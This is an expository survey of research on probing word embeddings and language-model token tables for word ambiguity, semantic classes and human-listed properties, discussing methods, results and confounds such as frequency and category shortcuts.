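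Two of the ten "unambiguous" entries have two classes in the data. "Sam Wyche" is labeled person and event, and "Old World" is labeled location and living thing. The probe nevertheless gave both a probability of 0.0 of being ambiguous. It may have relied on the kind of name, but the extra labels may also be errors or describe very rare uses. Frequency could also affect the predictions, because the ten ambiguous words occur 550 times on average and the ten unambiguous ones 130 times. Scaling the vectors does not rule this out, since a vector's direction also changes with frequency.

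Probes for particular classes did clearly worse on weighted sums than on word vectors. If the ambiguity probe worked by finding and counting classes, it should also have done worse on weighted sums, but its accuracies on the two kinds of vector differ by only 0.1 points. Part of its success may therefore come from properties that both kinds share, such as the type of name.

Twenty extreme cases cannot show how the probe classifies the other 44,230 test words. One could check this directly by training and testing it on single words only, or by comparing it with a baseline that is given the word's frequency and whether the entry is a phrase. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues had already selected 26,000 single-word entries for their comparison with public embeddings, but they report only class-by-class results for those entries.

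### Estimating ambiguity from neighbouring words

Other researchers have looked for signs of ambiguity without training a classifier, which avoids the question of what a classifier has learned from its labels. *Topology of Word Embeddings* measures ambiguity from a word's 50 nearest neighbours. It leaves out the word itself and represents each neighbour only by its direction from the word. It then grows a ball around each of the resulting points and merges points into clusters when their balls touch. The score is higher if the clusters merge late, as they should when the neighbours belong to separate meanings.

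The researchers tested the measure with fastText vectors on 100 ambiguous nouns and verbs from a 2010 competition. Its correlation with the number of senses that people had distinguished was 0.424 with a neighbourhood size of 50, the best of five sizes they tried on the same 100 words. Across 62,049 words in WordNet the correlation was only 0.085, so the measure accounts for less than one percent of the variation in the number of senses. They attribute the drop to their small training corpus and WordNet's fine sense distinctions. The measure is almost unrelated to word frequency, with a correlation of −0.006.

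Beekhuizen, Armstrong and Stevenson (2021), in *Probing Lexical Ambiguity*, compared groups of words instead of estimating a number for each word, and tested whether it matters if a word's senses are related. Their labels came from Wordsmyth, a dictionary that gives unrelated meanings separate entries and lists related senses under one entry. The dataset had 964 words with one sense, such as "tango", 4,096 polysemes, such as "chicken", and a group of homonyms, such as "bat". The abstract gives the number of homonyms as 355, but the method section gives 335, which fits the stated total of 5,395 words. The journal published *Erratum for Probing Lexical Ambiguity* in 2022, which is worth checking before relying on the exact figures.

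For each word, they computed four average cosines, comparing its vector with the vectors of its dictionary definitions, up to 100 Wikipedia passages that contain the word, up to 100 passages from film and television subtitles, and its 100 nearest neighbours. They expected these averages to be highest for words with one sense and lowest for homonyms.

The weighted-average theory predicts the same order. Suppose a word's vector is 0.9 times one sense vector plus 0.1 times another, and that each definition's vector equals the vector for its sense. If the senses are unrelated and their vectors are at right angles, the word's cosines with the two definitions are 0.99 and 0.11, which average 0.55. If the senses are related and their vectors have a cosine of 0.5, the average is 0.79. For a word with one sense, the average is 1.

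The researchers tried four public sets of vectors. Besides word2vec (trained with skip-gram) and GloVe, they used LSA (latent semantic analysis), an older method that compresses word counts, and NNSE (non-negative sparse embeddings), whose coordinates are mostly zero and never negative. In the table, M stands for words with one sense, P for polysemes and H for homonyms. The sign > marks a significantly higher average similarity, and a comma marks groups that did not differ significantly:

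| Vectors | Definitions | Wikipedia passages | Subtitle passages | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | M > P > H | M > P > H | M, P > H | M > P, H |
| GloVe | M > P > H | M < P, H | M < P > H | M, P > H |
| LSA | M > P > H | no differences | no differences | P < H |
| NNSE | M > P > H | M > P < H | M > P < H | M > P, H |

All four embeddings separated the three groups in the expected order when the researchers used dictionary definitions. With Wikipedia passages, only word2vec did so, and GloVe gave words with one sense the lowest similarity. Definitions are a strong test because they weight every sense equally, however rare it is in text. They also supply outside knowledge of the senses, as labels do for a probe.

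### How large the differences are, and the role of frequency

The effects the study quantifies are small. In a follow-up on the polysemes and homonyms only, Beekhuizen and colleagues predicted the word2vec similarities from the number of senses and whether the senses are related, using both factors together. With definitions, homonyms had an average cosine 0.027 lower than polysemes with the same number of senses, and each additional sense lowered it by 0.005, so unrelated meanings had about the same effect as five extra senses. With subtitle passages, the decreases were 0.007 for homonyms and 0.002 for each additional sense. With nearest neighbours, relatedness had no significant effect, and each additional sense lowered the cosine by 0.002.

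With Wikipedia passages, homonyms came out 0.009 higher than comparable polysemes. The researchers doubt that this reversal is meaningful, because the two factors overlap. The number of senses had a significant effect in the expected direction in all four comparisons, so this finding is more dependable. These results are differences between group averages. They do not measure how often a single word could be classified correctly, so they cannot be compared with the 81.2 percent on WIKI-PSE.

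Frequency could well explain the results instead, because a typical homonym in the full set was about seven times as frequent as a typical word with one sense. Beekhuizen and colleagues first excluded words outside the homonyms' frequency range. They then used regression to remove the effects of frequency and six other properties, such as number of syllables and similarity in spelling to other words, and compared what was left. Finally, they repeated the comparisons on 335 words per group, matched as closely as possible. The word2vec vectors still separated all three groups when compared with definitions. In the other three comparisons, they separated ambiguous from unambiguous words but no longer separated polysemes from homonyms.

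The regression controlled for word frequency in film and television subtitles, but the word2vec and GloVe vectors came from Wikipedia and news text. For both embeddings, in all four comparisons, the similarities correlated more strongly with Wikipedia frequency than with subtitle frequency. For word2vec, the correlations with Wikipedia frequency were between −0.15 and −0.38, so frequent words tended to have lower similarities, just as ambiguous words did. Some of the apparent effect of ambiguity could therefore be a remaining effect of frequency. Matching reduced the difference in typical frequency between homonyms and words with one sense from sevenfold to twofold, so the matched words give better evidence than the full set.

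For GloVe, the correlations with Wikipedia frequency were positive and much larger, between 0.49 and 0.85. Beekhuizen and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to frequency may explain GloVe's inconsistent results. Since GloVe and word2vec learned from the same text, the difference between them must come from the training method or its settings.

The researchers also tried three existing measures that use only a word's contexts, not its vector, and none separated all three groups. One of them, semantic diversity, measures how much a word's contexts differ, and its relation to ambiguity is disputed. Cevoli, Watkins and Rastle recalculated it in 2020 for 184 words and found that neither the number of unrelated meanings nor the number of related senses predicted it. A reply, *Semantic diversity is best measured with unscaled vectors*, repeated the analysis with the values published in 2013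 and found that words with more senses did have more diverse contexts.

### Senses in phrases and sentences

Bruera, Zamani and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy through the lens of psycholinguistic variables*, studied related senses in short phrases, so their results do not show whether a vector reveals how many senses a word has. They chose 25 nouns with a concrete and an abstract sense and combined each with four verbs. For example, "open the book" refers to the object and "explain the book" to its content. Twenty-five volunteers rated the noun in each of the 100 phrases for concreteness and for how strongly it involves each of the five bodily senses. The researchers then trained a linear model to predict the ratings from vectors.

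The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.72 for count-based vectors, 0.743 for fastText and 0.749 for Numberbatch, which adds information from a hand-built knowledge graph to static vectors. XGLM, a contextual language model, reached 0.771. In a separate test, the researchers held out all four phrases of a noun and checked whether the predicted ratings matched the right sense. XGLM was right 67.2 percent of the time on average (chance is 50 percent) and 88 percent for concreteness. It did better than the count-based and fastText vectors, though the differences were small.

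The good results for static vectors are weak evidence about what conflated vectors encode. To represent a noun in a phrase, Bruera and colleagues averaged its vector with the verb's. The vector of "book" is the same whether the verb is "open" or "explain", so only the verb can change the prediction. They also chose the verbs from lists of the most and least concrete ones, so the linear model could distinguish the senses by the verb's concreteness alone.

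Contextual models allow a cleaner test of whether a word's representation contains a general mark of ambiguity. In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) took 418 English words with one sense and 418 with several, with ten sentences for each. They balanced frequency and part of speech in their datasets. They then measured how similar a word's BERT vectors were across its ten sentences. The vectors of ambiguous words were less alike, even when all ten sentences used the same sense. They conclude that BERT had learned during training which words are ambiguous. Their measure cannot be applied to static embeddings, because a word has the same vector in every sentence and the similarity is always 1.

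*Probing the Representational Structure of Regular Polysemy via Sense Analogy Questions* (Li and Armstrong, 2024) uses BERT, a contextual model, to study words with the same pattern of senses, such as "chicken" and "lobster", which both name an animal and its meat. For static embeddings, Xue and colleagues tag each word in the training text with its part of speech and keep one vector for each word-tag pair. This separates the verb "run" from the noun "run", but "bat" the animal and "bat" the club still share a vector because both are nouns.

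## Probing for single properties listed by people

Some probing studies test for single properties, such as being dangerous, being yellow or having wheels. A property is something true of the thing a word names, whereas a sense is one of the word's meanings. The fruit is one sense of "lemon", and its properties include being yellow, sour and juicy and growing on trees. Senses divide a word's occurrences among them, but properties don't, because a lemon is sour whether or not the sentence mentions it. A property probe on a word with one sense therefore shows which parts of its meaning the vector encodes, without the effect of one sense dominating the others.

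### From lists of features to labels

The labels come from feature norms, which psychologists compile by asking people to list a thing's properties. The norms that McRae and colleagues published in 2005 cover 541 concrete nouns and are based on responses from 725 participants. They include a feature if at least five people listed it for the same noun. The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain in Cambridge published the CSLB norms in 2014. These cover 638 concepts and include features that at least two people listed. Thirty people described each concept by completing cues such as "has", "is", "does" and "made of".

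For each feature, a researcher trains a yes-or-no probe, using the concepts people listed the feature for as positive examples and all other concepts as negative examples. Most of the words have only one sense, and for the others the CSLB participants were told which sense to describe, so conflated senses are an unlikely reason for a probe to fail on these words.

The lists contain only what people thought to mention, so a missing feature does not mean the concept lacks it. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (Sommerauer and Fokkens, 2018) gives the example of "falcon", which the CSLB norms list as a bird but not as an animal. Of the 36 concepts listed as birds, 20 are not listed as having two legs, including the duck, the eagle and the flamingo. A probe that correctly predicted that a duck has two legs would be marked wrong.

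### Taxonomic and perceptual properties

A taxonomic property is a category something belongs to, such as animals, while an attributive property is a quality it has, such as its size or colour. Rubinstein and colleagues (2015), in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, trained classifiers to predict both kinds for concrete nouns, using four types of word vector. The average F1 was no higher than 0.37 for attributive properties, compared with 0.73 for taxonomic ones.

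Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, tested whether vectors encode perceptual features, which people know through sight, touch, taste or hearing. They used word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of news and two sets of GloVe vectors, one trained on 840 billion words of web text and the other on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news. After removing ambiguous words, they kept features with at least five concepts, leaving 267 features in the McRae norms and 775 in the CSLB norms.

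They trained one logistic regression per feature. Many features had only a handful of positive examples, so a probe with hundreds of weights could easily have memorised them. To prevent this, they penalised large weights. For each feature, they left out one word at a time and chose the penalty strength that best predicted the left-out words, giving the few positives the same total weight as the many negatives.

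Lucy and Gauthier used the McRae norms to form the hypothesis that perceptual features are harder to predict than taxonomic and functional ones, then tested it on the CSLB norms. Non-perceptual features had a higher median F1 than perceptual ones with the web GloVe vectors (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 7.7 to 24.0 points) and with word2vec (7.1 to 20.6). With the smaller GloVe set, the interval was −1.3 to 15.7, which includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. With those vectors, functional features scored far below perceptual ones on average.

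The groups overlap a great deal. With the web GloVe vectors, the perceptual features "is juicy", "is hard" and "has whiskers" scored above 50 percent, while the perceptual features "is chewy" and "is triangular" and the taxonomic feature "is a vessel" scored below it. The categories are also imprecise, since the CSLB norms classify swimming and flying as functional, although people can see both. Lucy and Gauthier describe holding out words only when choosing the penalties, so their F1 scores may include words the final probes trained on. That would inflate the scores, though it would not obviously favour one kind of feature.

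The scores for word2vec and web GloVe had a correlation of 0.83 across features, although the two were trained on different texts. Lucy and Gauthier see two possible reasons. Some features may have poor labels, which would lower the scores of any vectors, or all methods that learn from neighbouring words may miss the same properties. Their datasets were too small to distinguish these explanations. They also suspect that the gaps in people's lists made the vectors look worse than they are.

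*A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) similarly found that word vectors predicted social and cognitive attributes quite accurately but were less likely to contain perceptual, sensorimotor and spatial information. The study's attributes record how important a quality is to a concept, not its value, so a vector could show that colour matters for "lemon" without showing that lemons are yellow.

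Sommerauer (2022), in *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning*, offers an explanation based on what writers choose to mention. Readers already know that strawberries are red, so saying it adds nothing. Writers have more reason to mention a property that varies, such as the colour of apples, or one that makes an action possible, such as the sharpness of a knife. On this account, a vector should encode danger better than colour, because danger affects what people do with a thing and so which words appear near its name.

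### Comparing classifiers with full-vector similarity

Sommerauer and Fokkens tested this idea on eleven properties. They first repaired the labels by inferring some features from others, since a bird is also an animal and a food almost certainly has no wheels, and checked the results by hand. Crowd workers then judged whether a property applied to a word. Sommerauer and Fokkens counted "yes" and "mostly" as positive and "no" as negative, and left out "possibly". They gave the workers words similar to the positive examples to find difficult negatives. For "has wheels", they searched near "car", "sledge" and "ship".

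They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on the 300-dimensional Google News word2vec vectors, holding out one word at a time for testing. For comparison, they averaged the vectors of the positive training words and labelled the words closest to this average, or centroid, as positive. They tried the nearest 100 to 1,000 words in steps of 100 and reported the best result for each property.

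Comparing the classifier with full-vector similarity separates properties that a vector encodes from general resemblance between words. If both methods succeed, the result is hard to interpret because the positive words may simply be alike, as musical instruments are. On the unrepaired norms, both methods scored around 0.9 for "makes music". If the classifier succeeds and full-vector similarity fails, Sommerauer and Fokkens count the property as encoded, since the classifier must have used something that the words share despite their general differences. If both fail, the vectors probably do not encode the property, although too few examples could also make both fail.

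The table gives the F1 scores on the repaired data, with the higher of two runs for the neural network. The last column gives the score of a rule that always answers yes, calculated from the numbers of positive and negative words:

| Property | Expected to be learnable? | Full-vector similarity | Logistic regression | Neural network | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in cooking | yes | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
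| Is dangerous | yes | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Kills | yes | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Has wheels | possibly | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Found in seas | possibly | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Made of wood | no | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Is black | no | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Is red | no | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Is yellow | no | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Red and yellow had low scores with every method, as the researchers expected. The results for cooking, danger and killing show the pattern that counts as encoding. Predictions for individual words support this reading. The classifiers labelled "rhinoceros" as dangerous but not "giraffe" or "zebra". They also labelled "cocaine" and "hepatitis C" as dangerous, although both are far from the weapons that make up most of the positive examples. For "has wheels", they accepted "unicycle" and rejected "sled".

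The gap between the methods is partly due to the weakness of the similarity method. For cooking, danger and killing, it scored below the rule that labels every word positive. The Google News vocabulary has three million entries, so even the 1,000 words closest to the centroid can leave out most of the positive words in a small dataset. The centroid is also computed without the negative examples, which the classifiers learn from. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on a single number, the word's cosine with the centroid. Sommerauer and Fokkens propose this as future work.

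### Animals that are also food

To test senses directly, the researchers trained the probes on words that name only animals or only foods. They then tested the probes on sets that included "chicken", "rabbit" and "turkey", which, like "lamb", name both an animal and its meat.

The animal probe had an F1 of 0.88 and the food probe only 0.36. Full-vector similarity found no foods. If all of its positive answers were right, the food probe found about 8 of the 37 foods in the test set. Sommerauer and Fokkens had expected the classifiers to find both senses of each word, but the classifiers recognised only the predominant one.

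The weighted-average theory predicts this failure, because the probes were trained only on unambiguous words. The lack of meat terms such as "pork" and "beef" in the training words may also have contributed, because the probe had no examples of the kind of food that "chicken" names. Sommerauer and Fokkens use this gap to explain the failure of the similarity method, but it could have hurt the classifiers too. Retraining with meat terms would show how much of the failure is due to the vectors.

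### The category shortcut

Contrary to the predictions, the classifiers did well on "made of wood" and "is black". Sommerauer and Fokkens attribute this to the choice of examples. Many of the negative words for "made of wood" were animals and foods, and many of the positive words for "is black" were animals. A probe could score well by recognising these categories without any information about wood or colour.

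Suppose that most of the positive words for "has wings" are birds and most of the negative words are furniture and vegetables. Every bird has wings, so a probe that has learned only to recognise birds will get nearly every answer right. It will even get "sparrow" right when that word is held out, because its vector resembles those of other birds. The score then shows that the vectors encode the category bird, but not whether they encode having wings.

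Comparing the probe with full-vector similarity does not show whether the probe detects the property or only the categories of words that have it. If the positive words are birds, insects and aircraft, their centroid lies between three clusters and may be close to none of them, so the similarity method can fail. A classifier can learn the three categories separately and succeed. By the reasoning of the 2018 study, the property would count as encoded, although the classifier used only categories. This shortcut is harmless when researchers test for a semantic class such as food, because the category is what they want to find.

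Negative examples from the same category as the positive ones prevent a probe from succeeding by recognising the category alone. For the property "can fly", "seagull" is positive and "penguin" is negative. Both are seabirds with similar vectors, so to classify both correctly a probe has to use something that separates birds that fly from birds that do not. "Has wings" cannot be tested this way among birds, because penguins have wings too. Its difficult negatives have to come from another category, such as vehicles, where aeroplanes have wings and lorries do not. The positive words should also be varied, for example "seagull", "bee" and "aeroplane", so that no single category covers them.

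### A dataset with difficult negatives

Sommerauer built a dataset on these principles for 21 properties, with between 94 and 171 words each. To find candidates, she searched WordNet categories whose members differ in the property, such as birds and vehicles for the property of flying. She also took the 200 words closest to the centroid of known positive examples, many of which are similar to those examples but lack the property. The candidates covered a range of word frequencies and degrees of ambiguity.

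Crowd workers said whether they agreed with statements about the candidates, such as the claim that blood is a typical example of something red. Disagreement between annotators, which researchers often treat as a sign of careless work, can also arise because a word is ambiguous or a property is vague. Sommerauer therefore judged quality by whether each person's own answers contradicted one another, and checked this measure against expert annotations. Someone who agreed both that lemons are typically yellow and that they are never yellow would fail such a test. Some inconsistencies remained in the final labels, which count wolves and deer as swimmers, for example, but not lions and llamas.

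Sommerauer trained a logistic regression and four small neural networks on 60 percent of each set and tested them on the rest. The vectors came from three skip-gram embeddings, trained on Wikipedia, the Gigaword news corpus and Google News. She compared each score with that of a probe on a control task whose labels did not depend on the property. Seven properties beat the control with all three embeddings: flying, wings, wheels, laying eggs, being used in cooking, being juicy and being square. Nine fell below it with all three: rolling and eight perceptual properties (black, blue, green, red, hot, warm, cold and round). Results for the other five varied with the embedding. For example, yellow, wood and danger beat the control only with Wikipedia vectors, perhaps because an encyclopedia describes things more explicitly than news does.

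The most demanding test uses held-out words whose nearest neighbour in the training set has the opposite label. A probe that relies on resemblance will tend to get these words wrong. The results for some of the properties with Wikipedia vectors were:

| Property | Correct when the nearest training word has the opposite label | Correct when it has the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Used in cooking | 14 of 16 | 40 of 46 |
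| Lays eggs | 6 of 7 | 20 of 22 |
| Juicy | 13 of 20 | 29 of 37 |
| Red | 16 of 29 | 28 of 31 |
| Dangerous | 7 of 14 | 27 of 28 |
| Has wheels | 3 of 6 | 30 of 32 |
| Can fly | 5 of 12 | 33 of 36 |
| Cold | 1 of 7 | 24 of 25 |

The flying probe beat the control task but got fewer than half of its difficult words right. It correctly accepted "puffin", whose nearest training word was "penguin", but wrongly rejected "duck" and "pheasant", whose nearest training words were "rabbit" and "deer". Three of its seven mistakes, "jet", "bomber" and "twinjet", were closest to "interceptor", which the dataset labels as unable to fly. That label looks like an error, since an interceptor is usually a fighter aircraft. The danger probe missed "club", whose nearest training word was "starter". This may be a case of conflation, with the sports sense outweighing the weapon sense.

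Small datasets do not explain the failures, because probes can learn from equally few words when the vectors carry a clear signal. Sommerauer built 20 sets that matched the originals in size and balance, in which the probes had to pick out words for women, such as "nun" and "actress". On 13 of them, the probes got at least 80 percent of the difficult words right.

Sommerauer concludes that the probes mostly learned fine-grained categories and that the vectors probably don't encode perceptual properties. Her analysis of the Wikipedia and Gigaword texts supports this. For most properties, words that name the property, such as "red", do appear near the positive examples. But the stronger signals came from the names of other things with the same property, such as one bird's name near another's, and from related words, such as "pilot" near aircraft. With Wikipedia vectors, only the probe for being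 square did better than the one for cooking in the difficult test, and it had just three difficult words. The positive words for cooking were also the most alike compared with their negatives, so even this dataset may not have fully removed the shortcut.

### Reading a property off a line

Semantic projection tests for a property without training a classifier, so it has no labelled examples from which to learn a shortcut. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, draw a line between words with opposite meanings, such as "small" and "large", and measure how far along it each animal's vector falls. They use three words for each end and average the nine differences between them. With $a_i$ for the vectors of "small", "little" and "tiny", and $b_j$ for those of "large", "big" and "huge", the line and the score of a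 word $w$ are

$$s=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}(b_j-a_i),\qquad \text{score}(w)=\frac{v_w\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert}$$

The subtraction removes what the two ends share, such as being adjectives of size, and keeps the direction in which they differ. When Grand and colleagues projected the words onto one end alone, the median correlation with human ratings fell to 0.06. In an earlier version of the study, *Semantic projection* (2018), they measured how well the nine lines for a feature agree. The average cosine between one line and the mean of the other eight was 0.53, compared with about 0.10 for lines from other features. The choice of opposites therefore matters, and averaging reduces its influence.

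They tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or cities by cost, using GloVe vectors. For each combination, 25 people rated the items on a sliding scale. The median correlation between ratings and projections was 0.47, and the correlation exceeded 0.5 for 25 of the 52 combinations. Correlations ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. For a typical combination, the projection put 65 percent of the pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50 percent by chance. People agreed closely in most of the tests, so noisy ratings explain little of the shortfall.

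Each test compares things within one category, so a projection that only separated animals from clothes could not succeed. This makes semantic projection stricter than a probe with badly chosen negatives, although finer groups within a category, such as pets and predators, could still help it. A low correlation is weaker evidence that the vectors lack a property than a trained probe's failure would be, because the chosen line may point the wrong way, while a probe can search for a better direction. Projection also needs a pair of opposites, which exists for size but not for having wheels.

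An ambiguous word causes the same problem for a projection as for a linear probe, because under the weighted-average theory its score is a weighted average of its senses' scores. Suppose that, on the size scale, "crane" the bird scores 2 and "crane" the machine scores 8. If 70 percent of the word's occurrences refer to the bird, the vector of "crane" scores 3.8, which is too large for the bird and too small for the machine.

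## Probes on the token vectors inside language models

Contextual language models also start with a single vector for "crane", whatever the sentence. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, looks up each input word's vector in a fixed table and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention adjusts every word's vector using the vectors of other words in the text. By the later layers, a "crane" that builds a nest and a "crane" that lifts steel can have quite different vectors. But the initial table is a static word embedding, and researchers can probe it just as they probe skip-gram or GloVe vectors.

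### Two tables with tokens as rows

The starting vectors are the model's input embeddings. A second table, the unembedding matrix, turns the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. If $h$ is the output vector and $w_v$ is the row for vocabulary entry $v$, the score of that entry is

$$\ell_v=h\cdot w_v$$

and entries with higher scores get higher probabilities. Some models use one table for both purposes.

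*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) describes how each prediction in training pulls the unembedding row of the word that came next towards $h$ and pushes all the other rows away. Skip-gram updates its output vectors in almost the same way, but uses the vector of a single neighbouring word in place of $h$. Words that follow similar text should therefore end up with similar rows.

The rows stand for tokens, which are not always words. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for "infrequent", so the model splits it into "in", "fr", "e" and "quent". A common word can have several rows. RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, has separate tokens for "dog" and "Dog", and for the same word with and without a space before it. Separate rows can reduce conflation. If "Apple" and "apple" each have a row, much of the company sense goes into the first and much of the fruit sense into the second, whereas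 WIKI-PSE lowercases all text and merges them. Splitting words into pieces increases conflation, because a piece such as "ford" gets one vector for all the longer names that contain it.

### WordNet categories in the unembedding matrix

He and colleagues probed the unembedding rows of Pythia-160M, a language model with about 160 million parameters whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They wanted to know when the rows begin to reflect word meaning. They labeled tokens with WordNet's supersenses, keeping the 35 categories with at least 20 whole-word tokens. For each category, they trained a logistic regression on two thirds of the rows to separate the category's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, and tested it on the remaining third. They repeated this at 32 points in training.

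They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's recall on tokens in the category and on tokens outside it. A probe that labels every token as outside the category scores 0.5, however rare the category is. The median score across the 35 categories rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end.

He and colleagues counted a category as readable once its score was at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above its starting value at three successive checkpoints. All 35 categories became readable by step 1,000 of 143,000, 19 of them at step 256. In Pythia-1B, a larger model, the median category became readable at step 512 and the last one at step 2,000. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) had already compared the geometry of both tables with semantic and grammatical structure during training.

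The probes might have relied on surface features, since tokens in a category can be similar in length or frequency. He and colleagues trained a probe on these features alone, and the median probe on the rows did better from step 512 onwards. They also drew random sets of tokens that matched each category on these features, and shuffled the labels among similar tokens. By step 1,000, every category scored above the 95th percentile of the results from both the random sets and the shuffled labels. They ran these checks only on Pythia-160M.

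The labels limit what this experiment shows about ambiguous words. He and colleagues assigned a word to a category only if at least 60 percent of its WordNet senses belonged there. A word with two senses in different categories therefore belongs to neither, and its tokens are negative examples for both. So the probes had to find the main category of fairly unambiguous words, and would have lost points for detecting a minority sense. Plurals are also negative examples unless WordNet lists them as separate words, so an animal probe that accepted "dogs" would be marked wrong.

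A probe can also have high balanced accuracy despite making many false positives. An average category has about 93 tokens among the roughly 17,000 rows of the test set. A probe that finds 80 percent of these tokens and correctly rejects 94.8 percent of the others has a balanced accuracy of 0.874, but it accepts about 74 right tokens and almost 900 wrong ones. The rows clearly hold information about the categories, but a score of 0.874 does not mean that a probe could compile a clean list of animals, for example.

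### Keeping the variants of a word together

He and colleagues had divided the tokens at random, so "Dog" could be in the training set while "dog" was in the test set. Of the 3,249 positive test tokens, 1,199 (37 percent) had a variant of the same word in the training set. A probe could classify such a token correctly by recognising the word, without learning anything about animals in general.

They repeated the experiment with all variants of a word (tokens that differ only in capital letters and spaces) on the same side of the split. The final median fell from 0.874 to 0.841 for Pythia-160M and by 0.060 for Pythia-1B, so most of the signal did not depend on the variants. Of the 35 categories, 34 still became readable by step 1,000. The exception was WordNet's category for relations, which has only 24 tokens from 14 words. Its score stayed at 0.500 throughout training, so its earlier success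 came entirely from the probe recognising words from its training set.

Grouping the variants hardly changed the results early in training. At steps 256 and 512, the typical difference between the two splits was no more than 0.005, compared with about 0.04 at the end. This is probably because the rows for "dog" and "Dog" become very similar only later, so before then, training a probe on one does little to help it classify the other. If so, the leak is most serious in fully trained models, which are the ones researchers usually probe.

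### Clusters in the input table

A model could use its input vectors only as labels and represent word meaning only in later layers. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) tested this in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* without training a classifier. They used k-means, which groups nearby vectors, to divide the input vectors of RoBERTa-base (50,265 tokens in 768 dimensions) into 200 clusters. They set aside 74 clusters that contained mostly word pieces and symbols, or only a few tokens. Of the remaining 126, they listed 67 whose words clearly belonged together by meaning, such as body parts, countries and musical terms.

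Their second test used ratings that psychologists had collected from people, which avoids relying on the researchers' own reading of the clusters. It covered five attributes: pleasantness, concreteness, tabooness, the age at which people learn a word, and iconicity, or how far a word's form resembles its meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod divided each scale into bins and counted how many words of a cluster fell into each. If a cluster has $m$ rated words, with $C_i$ of them in bin $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of all rated words in that bin, the probability of exactly these counts in a random draw is

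$$P=\frac{m!}{\prod_i C_i!}\prod_i p_i^{C_i}$$

They then drew 100,000 random sets of the same size and counted the cluster as sensitive to the attribute if its probability was lower than those of almost all the random sets. In a cluster with words such as "horrible" and "disgusting", for example, 270 of the 340 rated words have a pleasantness score below 4, compared with 18 percent of all rated words.

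Of the 200 clusters, 73 were sensitive to at least one attribute:

| Attribute | Sensitive clusters |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age of learning | 36 |
| Pleasantness | 27 |
| Iconicity | 9 |
| Tabooness | 6 |

Chance can't explain the number of sensitive clusters. The study made 1,000 comparisons with a threshold of 0.00005, so chance alone should produce 0.05 sensitive clusters on average. A few of the results are still unreliable, including two for tabooness that each rest on a single rated word.

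A cluster may also be sensitive to an attribute only because it reflects something related. For example, one cluster that passed the taboo test consists of medical terms. Grindrod and Grindrod reply that clusters based purely on grammar or word form could not plausibly line up with such attributes. This argument is convincing for pleasantness but less so for concreteness, since several of their clusters contain only adverbs, which are mostly abstract. They doubt their own iconicity result, because short words tend to be more iconic.

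The study is evidence that the input table encodes meaning, but it cannot show whether a row encodes several meanings. K-means puts each token into exactly one cluster based on the distance between whole vectors, so the dominant sense usually determines where an ambiguous token goes. One cluster, which Grindrod and Grindrod describe as generic company names, contains "Aurora", "Legacy" and "Summit". These words have other meanings, and the capital letters may have helped to separate the names from the ordinary nouns.

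Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, trained classifiers on token vectors, mainly to predict part of speech. They used TinyStories-8M, a small model for children's stories, and trained the probes on 80 percent of the tokens and tested them on the rest. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive token above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes averaged 0.84 when the model was trained on English from scratch. They averaged 0.68 to 0.70 when the model was first trained on an artificial language of brackets and then only its token tables were adjusted to English. What a token table encodes may therefore depend on the layers that use it, although the adjusted tables were also trained on only about 13 million tokens of English.

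### What context adds, layer by layer

Zhao and colleagues used the semantic classes of WIKI-PSE to compare BERT's static embedding table with the layers above it. The nearest neighbours of "suit" in the table include "lawsuit", "slacks" and "suited", so a single vector covers the legal case, the clothing and the verb. The class probes had an F1 of 0.652 on these vectors, close to the scores for fastText (0.626) and GloVe (0.680) but far below the 0.787 for skip-gram vectors trained on WIKI-PSE itself. Part of the shortfall probably comes from splitting words into tokens. They averaged the pieces of each split word, and the pieces of a rare name may carry little information about what it refers to.

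For the layers, they trained the same kind of probe on individual occurrences. "Airheads", for example, is both a candy and a film, so its vector in a sentence about the candy is a positive example for the food probe, and its vector in a sentence about the film is a negative one. They scored each combination of word and class once, and counted it as correct if the probe was right on at least half of the sampled sentences. The F1 scores for some of BERT's twelve layers, alongside those for each word's averaged vector from the same layer, were:

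| Layer | Vector of one occurrence | Average over the word's occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.744 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 0.737 | 0.773 |
| 7 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| 10 | 0.828 | 0.809 |
| 12 | 0.831 | 0.806 |

Measured this way, context adds about 0.18, from 0.652 for the static table to 0.831 for the last layer. The largest gain from one layer to the next is the first, and the last three layers add almost nothing.

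The difference is only a rough measure, because the static probes predict whether a word ever has a class, while the layer probes predict whether it has the class in a particular sentence. The layer probes also had about 2.2 million training examples, compared with 35,399 words for the static probes.

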